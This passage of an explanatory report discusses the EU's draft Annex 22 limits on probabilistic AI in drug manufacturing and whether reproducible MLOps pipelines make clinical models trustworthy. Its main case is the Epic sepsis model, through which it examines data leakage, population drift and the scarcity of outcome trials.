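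- When the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it answer "undecided".

Annex 22 was not final in early November 2026. The consultation ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025. EMA (2026) reported in February that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments and that the final document should appear by the end of the year. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Bhandari, 2026) still described the annex as a consultation draft on November 4.

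The exclusions may also change. In *Good manufacturing practice*, its page for a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, EMA asks experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters have to decide whether to judge a model by its possible effect on patients and products instead of by whether it is deterministic.

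### Protection or lost opportunity

Supporters of the limits can argue that a system stays validated only while it is sufficiently like the one that passed the tests, a point Drapeau (2026) makes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. A supplier can change a remote language model without the manufacturer noticing. The manufacturer also cannot prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. In addition, a high probability for the next word does not mean that a statement is true.

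Repeatable output also reduces the number of tests a model needs. A deterministic model needs one test per input. If a probabilistic model gives a dangerous answer to a certain input 2% of the time, a tester would need to run that input about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem.

Opposition comes largely from industry. ISPE (2025), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, told the EMA that the exclusions would hold back innovation and asked it to allow advanced models where manufacturers can justify them with a risk analysis. ISPE objected to sorting uses into only "critical" and "non-critical". It cited an international guideline for regulators and drug companies, revised under the EMA's lead, that treats risk as a matter of degree. It also pointed out that the draft does not define a "direct" impact. ISPE's members would benefit from looser rules, but its objection about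 the missing definition is still valid.

Drapeau adds that drug companies already validate processes that vary, such as tests on living cells, by measuring the variation and keeping it within limits. People vary too, and companies manage this by training them, giving them procedures and naming who is responsible. He concludes that a company should assess the person, the version of the system and the task together, and reassess when any of them changes.

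Human reviewers, however, can miss errors that show up only across many cases. Bhandari advised a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Quality staff approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. The company did not notice that one site never received a high rating until it compared several months of ratings by site. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". This site did packaging, so its reports lacked those words. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

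A fully deterministic tool could have made the same mistake, and would then have repeated it whenever it received the same input. The draft's rules on monitoring inputs and controlling changes address this failure more directly than its ban on probabilistic output does.

The ban also rests on determinism, which engineers can now add to language models. With fixed weights, temperature zero and the batch-invariant kernels described earlier, an open language model can produce the same output for the same input every time on one type of machine. It would meet the draft's definitions of static and deterministic, yet the draft excludes all language models by name. An ordinary image model, by contrast, could accept a borderline vial in one batch of images and reject it in another because of rounding, and the draft does not specify how much variation is tolerable.

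A better rule would probably require a frozen, identifiable version of any model in critical use, measure how much its answers vary, and limit that variation more strictly where an error could do more harm. This rule would allow some models that the draft excludes. A drug factory still couldn't make critical decisions with a remote model that the supplier can change without notice, such as the one that reads the nurses' notes for the sepsis model.

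## Whether a reproducible and auditable pipeline makes a model trustworthy

Rules on validation and change control assume that a model with known versions, tested changes and good records deserves more trust than a model without them. A clinical model is trustworthy if doctors and nurses have good reason to rely on it for a particular use, whether or not they actually do. The argument that a pipeline contributes to this has four premises:

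1. Trust in a clinical model rests partly on people finding its failures, explaining them and correcting them.
2. To do that, they have to reconstruct how the model and its output came about.
3. Reconstruction needs versioned inputs, stored environments and automatic records.
4. Teams that have the tools for this do keep usable records.

If all four are true, a hospital with such a pipeline can correct its model's failures more easily, so the model deserves somewhat more trust. It does not follow that the model predicts sepsis well or that its alerts help anyone. People who call a model trustworthy just because its pipeline is reproducible are also assuming that a well-recorded pipeline cannot contain a serious error.

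### Good records or good outcomes

A model can be traceable without helping patients. Doctors trust a drug mainly because patients who took it in trials did better than patients who didn't, and they prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works. By that standard, a hospital should first ask for evidence that the model improves patients' outcomes and treat the pipeline's records as secondary.

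Very few medical AI products could supply such evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) checked every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They followed links in the FDA's public summaries to registered trials and ran automated searches of PubMed, an index of medical papers. They connected 34 devices to a registered trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Only three devices had a study whose main measure mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit.

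The true number is probably a little higher than three, because both searches could have missed a trial that the FDA's summary did not link to or that used another name for the device. In addition, more than three quarters of the devices are for radiology, where it may be hard to connect a tool that measures an organ on a scan to a patient's survival. But an earlier count also found few randomized trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared through 2023. Public documents gave details of a study for 368 of them, and six of those studies were randomized trials.

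A hospital that had to choose between perfect records and a good trial should choose the trial. However, a trial's result applies to the version researchers tested. Drug companies have the same problem with batches. A trial shows that the drug works, and the factory's batch records show that a particular bottle contains that drug. Each retrained model is like a new batch, and it may differ from the last one in ways nobody intended.

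The hospital could not solve this by running a new trial for each version. Suppose 15% of its sepsis patients die and the alerts could reduce this to 13.5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 17,000 sepsis patients. If the hospital treats 1,000 a year, the trial would take 17 years, and the team would retrain the model 68 times during it. Several hospitals together could finish sooner, but not within three months. To apply an old trial's results to the July model, someone has to show how that model differs from the one in the trial, which requires records of both.

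Scarce outcome evidence also makes it more important to catch failures after a product is in use. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 cleared devices in which 6% had recall events, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. The first premise is therefore true with the qualifier "partly."

### Testing a model of unknown origin

People can find a model's failures without knowing how anyone built it. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a product of Epic Systems, which sells patient record software. The model turns the data in a patient's record into a risk score between 0 and 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. (Abulibdeh and colleagues put it in more than half of US hospitals, but that seems to be the share that used any of Epic's software.)

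*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the outcomes of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group that an alert could have helped most. The study required stored scores and patient records, but not Epic's code or training data.

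To explain the result, the researchers had to know how Epic had built the model. One of them, Karandeep Singh, gave two reasons in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition of sepsis, but he considered that definition the wrong one for hospitals and patients.

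The hospital could do little with this explanation except raise the threshold or switch the alerts off. Only Epic could change the labels and retrain the model, and it released a second version in 2022.

Still, Singh's explanation took a description of the labels and their timing, which would fit on one page. Nobody had to compare hashes or repeat the training. The second premise is therefore too strong as it stands, because the amount of reconstruction depends on the task:

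- To find out that a model performs badly, people need its scores and the patients' outcomes.
- To explain a pattern of failures, they usually need a description of the data, labels and inputs.
- To explain one patient's score, they need the exact model file and the inputs as they stood at that moment.
- To correct a fault and show that nothing else changed, they need to be able to rebuild the model.

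If the inquiry finds a fault in the January cleaning step, for example, the hospital must be able to rebuild the model without it.

### Lighter tools for small teams

A hospital that has to reconstruct a model does not necessarily need an orchestrator, a registry and a cluster of machines. Two data scientists with one model might improve safety more by spending the money on reviewing missed cases with the ward's nurses.

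The heavier tools take more work to adopt. Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* that a pipeline framework requires developers to rewrite their code as connected steps, whereas a tool that only records experiments takes a few extra lines. At The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, several projects share a curated copy of the patient records, organized into 18 tables. Yan and colleagues say the main disadvantage of this copy is the time and resources it took to create. They also decided against a feature store, a central collection of precomputed model inputs, although standard advice recommends one. Their projects differ so much in patients and timing that a shared program with separate settings for each project suited them better.

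Small teams can build a proper pipeline, but slowly. *Making a Pipeline Production-Ready* (Lawand, Lam et al., 2025) describes SPIRA, a University of São Paulo project to detect breathing problems from voice recordings. The researchers published their first training code in 2020. One student reorganized it for a bachelor's thesis in 2023, and two more split it into separate, tested steps for another thesis in 2024. The students' work may have cost the project little, but the training pipeline alone took until 2024.

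For the sepsis model, a much simpler arrangement could meet the third premise. One script, kept in Git, runs all the steps in order. Each run gets its own read-only folder with the extract, the model file and the container image. The script ends by writing a manifest with the hashes of everything in the folder and emailing the manifest's hash to the hospital's records office, which the data scientists do not control. The ward server keeps its own log of predictions.

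Unlike an orchestrator, this arrangement has no automatic retries, parallel steps or screen showing the state of each run, but these matter little for four runs a year. It also lacks separate accounts and permissions, so the team would have to record approvals elsewhere. With ten models and several teams, the script would become hard to manage, and an orchestrator would start to be worth using.

The hospital should not give up the word "automatic" in the third premise. People who keep a log by hand are most likely to skip an entry when they are in a hurry, and investigators may need to trace exactly those rushed changes. The premise is sound as a list of functions, and cheap tools can provide them.

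### What teams keep in practice

Whether teams with these tools keep usable records is an empirical question, and researchers have gathered surprisingly little evidence on it.

Some of the apparent evidence doesn't measure reproducibility. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Operationalizing Machine Learning Applications in Health Care*, searched four databases and found 19 studies that had applied MLOps in health care, at least as a proof of concept. They rated 13 as fully mature, meaning that the system monitors the model and retrains it when performance falls. The rating depends on nothing else, so a team could reach the top level without saving any old datasets.

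The scale also penalizes caution. Oravizio, a Finnish medical device that predicts the risks of joint replacement surgery, got the lowest rating because its makers had frozen the model to comply with EU device law. Of the 19 studies, 12 used existing databases, and only three tested their models on outside data as well as their own. Most of the "mature" systems were therefore closer to demonstrations than to pipelines backed by years of patient records.

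Zampetti and colleagues studied how developers use the tools. They began with nearly 54,000 entries for GitHub projects that depended on one of eight open-source frameworks. They then removed tutorials, examples and projects with fewer than ten stars (users' bookmarks), which left 969 projects. The table shows how many used each framework in their code. A project can be counted under more than one framework.

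| Main purpose | Frameworks and number of projects |
|---|---|
| Recording experiments and models | Weights & Biases 447, MLflow 400 |
| Defining a pipeline | Prefect 79, Metaflow 18, Kedro 15 |
| Checking data and models | Evidently AI 23, Deepchecks 5 |
| Deploying models | BentoML 22 |

Recording tools were far more common than pipeline tools, and only 24 projects ran any of the frameworks from GitHub's automated workflows. MLflow was a dependency of 644 projects, but the researchers found only 400 that used it. The study covered public projects and left out Airflow and Kubeflow, so hospitals and companies may do better.

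Recording tools save only what the developer chooses to log, unless someone turns on automatic logging. Zampetti and colleagues print an introductory example in which a program logs one training setting, the error as it falls, and a short text file. If a hospital copied this example, its record of the January run would contain nothing about the patients whose data was used.

Teams also tend to add records late. Shome and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners, about two of whom worked in health care. Ten described work on monitoring and logging, which included building audit trails, and eight described work on automation, which included containers. They did this work while turning a finished prototype into a product. By then the team may already have chosen the inputs, the labels and the type of model, and its reasons may exist only in a notebook. One practitioner stressed the need to carry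 such notes over so that the team could later justify choosing a model or filtering out some data.

SPIRA shows that a run can be repeatable and still hard to understand. Its first version fixed the seeds for Python, NumPy and PyTorch and used deterministic convolution routines. Yet the student who reorganized the code had to read it line by line to work out what its developers had intended, which Lawand and colleagues compare to archaeology. An investigator could have rerun that code without learning why it handled the recordings as it did.

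The Toronto hospital offers the best evidence that a health care team can do this well. It keeps versions and lineage, and it also puts each new model through a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients but nobody on the ward sees the scores. Once a model is in use, the team checks every night whether its inputs or predictions have shifted. But Yan and colleagues describe their own platform, which began in 2023, and they do not report whether anyone has tried to trace an old prediction.

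The other studies don't test this either. Nirujan and colleagues concluded from their review that existing systems rarely connect signals from a running model with its lineage and the people responsible for it, a connection that an inquiry needs. A researcher could test for it by asking a team to trace 20 old scores chosen at random. A team that traced all 20 could be 95% confident of being able to trace at least 86% of its scores. Until someone does this at a range of hospitals, the fourth premise is plausible for well-run teams but unproven in general.

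### How a pipeline repeats data leakage

Even if all four premises are true of the sepsis hospital, its model could still be badly wrong, because a reproducible pipeline also reproduces any mistake in its design.

Data leakage is the most important example of a flaw that rerunning a pipeline doesn't reveal. Suppose a sepsis model's inputs include whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Of 1,000 test patients, 100 have sepsis, and 80 of those already have an order when the model scores them, as do 90 of the 900 patients without sepsis. A model that used only this input would have a respectable AUC of 0.85 every time the full test was rerun. But doctors already suspect an infection in the patients with orders. Among the other 830 patients, 20 have sepsis, and the model gives all 830 the same score, so its AUC for them is 0.5.

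This would also explain the March case. If nobody on the ward suspected sepsis that evening, nobody would have ordered antibiotics, and the missing order would have lowered the patient's score. The inquiry could verify every hash, rebuild the January model bit for bit and get 0.24 again. Even with every record correct, the model would be least useful for the patients whose sepsis staff had missed.

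Leakage is common in published research. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed papers in which researchers had reported errors in their own fields, and found that leakage affected 294 papers across 17 fields. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), had counted 329 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's website of the same name had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

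Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of errors rather than sampling papers at random, so these figures do not show what share of all papers have leakage. They regard the total as a lower bound. They also call leakage a reproducibility problem, in the sense that a paper's claim fails once someone removes the error. A study with leakage can still be fully reproducible in the narrower, computational sense.

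The Epic model had a problem much like the one in the antibiotics example. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It calculated the model's AUC three times, each time leaving out more of the late predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught |
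|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians had recognized it | 0.47 | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered at least one of antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria, so a model could be early by the formal definition and still be later than the doctor. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that some of the data the model uses may reflect, perhaps unintentionally, what clinicians already think.

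Part of the drop may occur because fewer test results are available early in a stay, which would make any model do worse. The researchers tried to separate the two effects by grouping patients by the amount of data available and by training a simple comparison model without clinicians' orders. Even so, an AUC of 0.47 means the model could not pick out sepsis patients before their doctors did.

A pipeline can check for leakage if someone adds the checks. Yan and colleagues shuffle one input at a time among patients to see how much the model depends on it, remove suspicious inputs and retrain, and run the silent trial. The silent trial exposes values that nobody has entered yet when the model makes its prediction. It would not by itself expose the antibiotics problem, because the order is already in the record when the model runs. The hospital would have to leave out predictions made after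 the order, as Kamran and colleagues did.

Good records make such an analysis much easier. The hospital's lineage lists the model's inputs, and its prediction log gives the time of every score, so an auditor who suspected leakage could repeat the three calculations within days. But the suspicion has to come from someone who knows how sepsis care works. Lyon (2024), in *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*, reports that Narayanan and 18 other researchers have published 32 recommended practices for research that uses machine learning.

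### What happened to Epic's model

The second version of the Epic model uses a different type of algorithm, and each hospital can adapt it to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

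The correction was thus an improvement, though some leakage may remain. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version silently on 198,494 visits in the Boston area. Its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, but did not fall when they used blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff. The two teams filtered the predictions differently, which may explain the disagreement.

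Hospitals also did not always correct a failure once it was found. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version, according to Epic.

Both tests of the new version used a definition of sepsis that requires a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed, and who never got treatment, therefore does not count as a case, a limitation that Wong and colleagues acknowledge. A pipeline that applied the definition flawlessly would leave out the same patients every time. The choice of definition also changes the results. Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 sepsis cases and an AUC of 0.89 under one common definition, and 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94 under another.

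A hospital's patients can also change while the model stays the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the original model's alerts around each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks after that case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but alerts per day had risen by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 21%. The researchers did not test whether the extra alerts were wrong, and some may have been right, because the remaining patients were also sicker. At Michigan, the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

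Rerunning the training would not have revealed this, because the code, data and model were unchanged. Monitoring could have, if it detected the change quickly enough. The Toronto team's nightly checks cover the previous month. If the share of patients with alerts jumped from 9% to 21% overnight, a 30-day average would have reached only about 12% a week later. The sepsis hospital should also watch daily figures and take nurses' complaints as seriously as the dashboard.

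A model can also be accurate and still fit badly into the work of a ward. Wong and colleagues' study of the four health systems found that, over a 12-hour horizon, hospitals using the new Epic version would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from one hospital could fail at the next. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the original version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

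The original version seems to have helped in at least one setting. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, gave emergency staff and pharmacists access to Epic's sepsis warnings in a randomized trial. Patients whose caregivers saw the warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital than patients who received usual care. The results appeared in early 2022, before Epic released the second version. One trial in one emergency department is not conclusive, but a model with a poor AUC in Michigan may have improved care in Ohio because a pharmacist was ready to act on the alert, which the model's lineage would not record.

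The table sorts five kinds of failure by what the sepsis hospital's pipeline would do about each. The entries apply if the hospital keeps the versions, logs and protected records described in earlier sections and monitors the model while it is in use.

| Failure | Example at the hospital | What the pipeline does | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data version | The April run trains on January's extract | Prevents it if the run checks the data's hash first; otherwise reveals it afterward | Someone to specify the right extract |
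| Silent code change | A developer starts deleting high lactate values and tells nobody | Reveals it, because each run records its commit | A reviewer who knows that high values can be real |
| Data leakage | Antibiotic orders give away what doctors already suspect | Misses it and repeats it exactly, unless someone has added a test for it | A clinician to question the inputs, and a test on predictions made before treatment |
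| Population drift | An epidemic changes who is on the wards | Reveals it through monitoring; a rerun misses it | Daily figures, and someone with authority to pause the alerts |
| Poor clinical fit | Nurses get too many false alerts, or get them too late to act | Misses it, although the alert counts may give a hint | Observation on the ward and a trial that measures patient outcomes |
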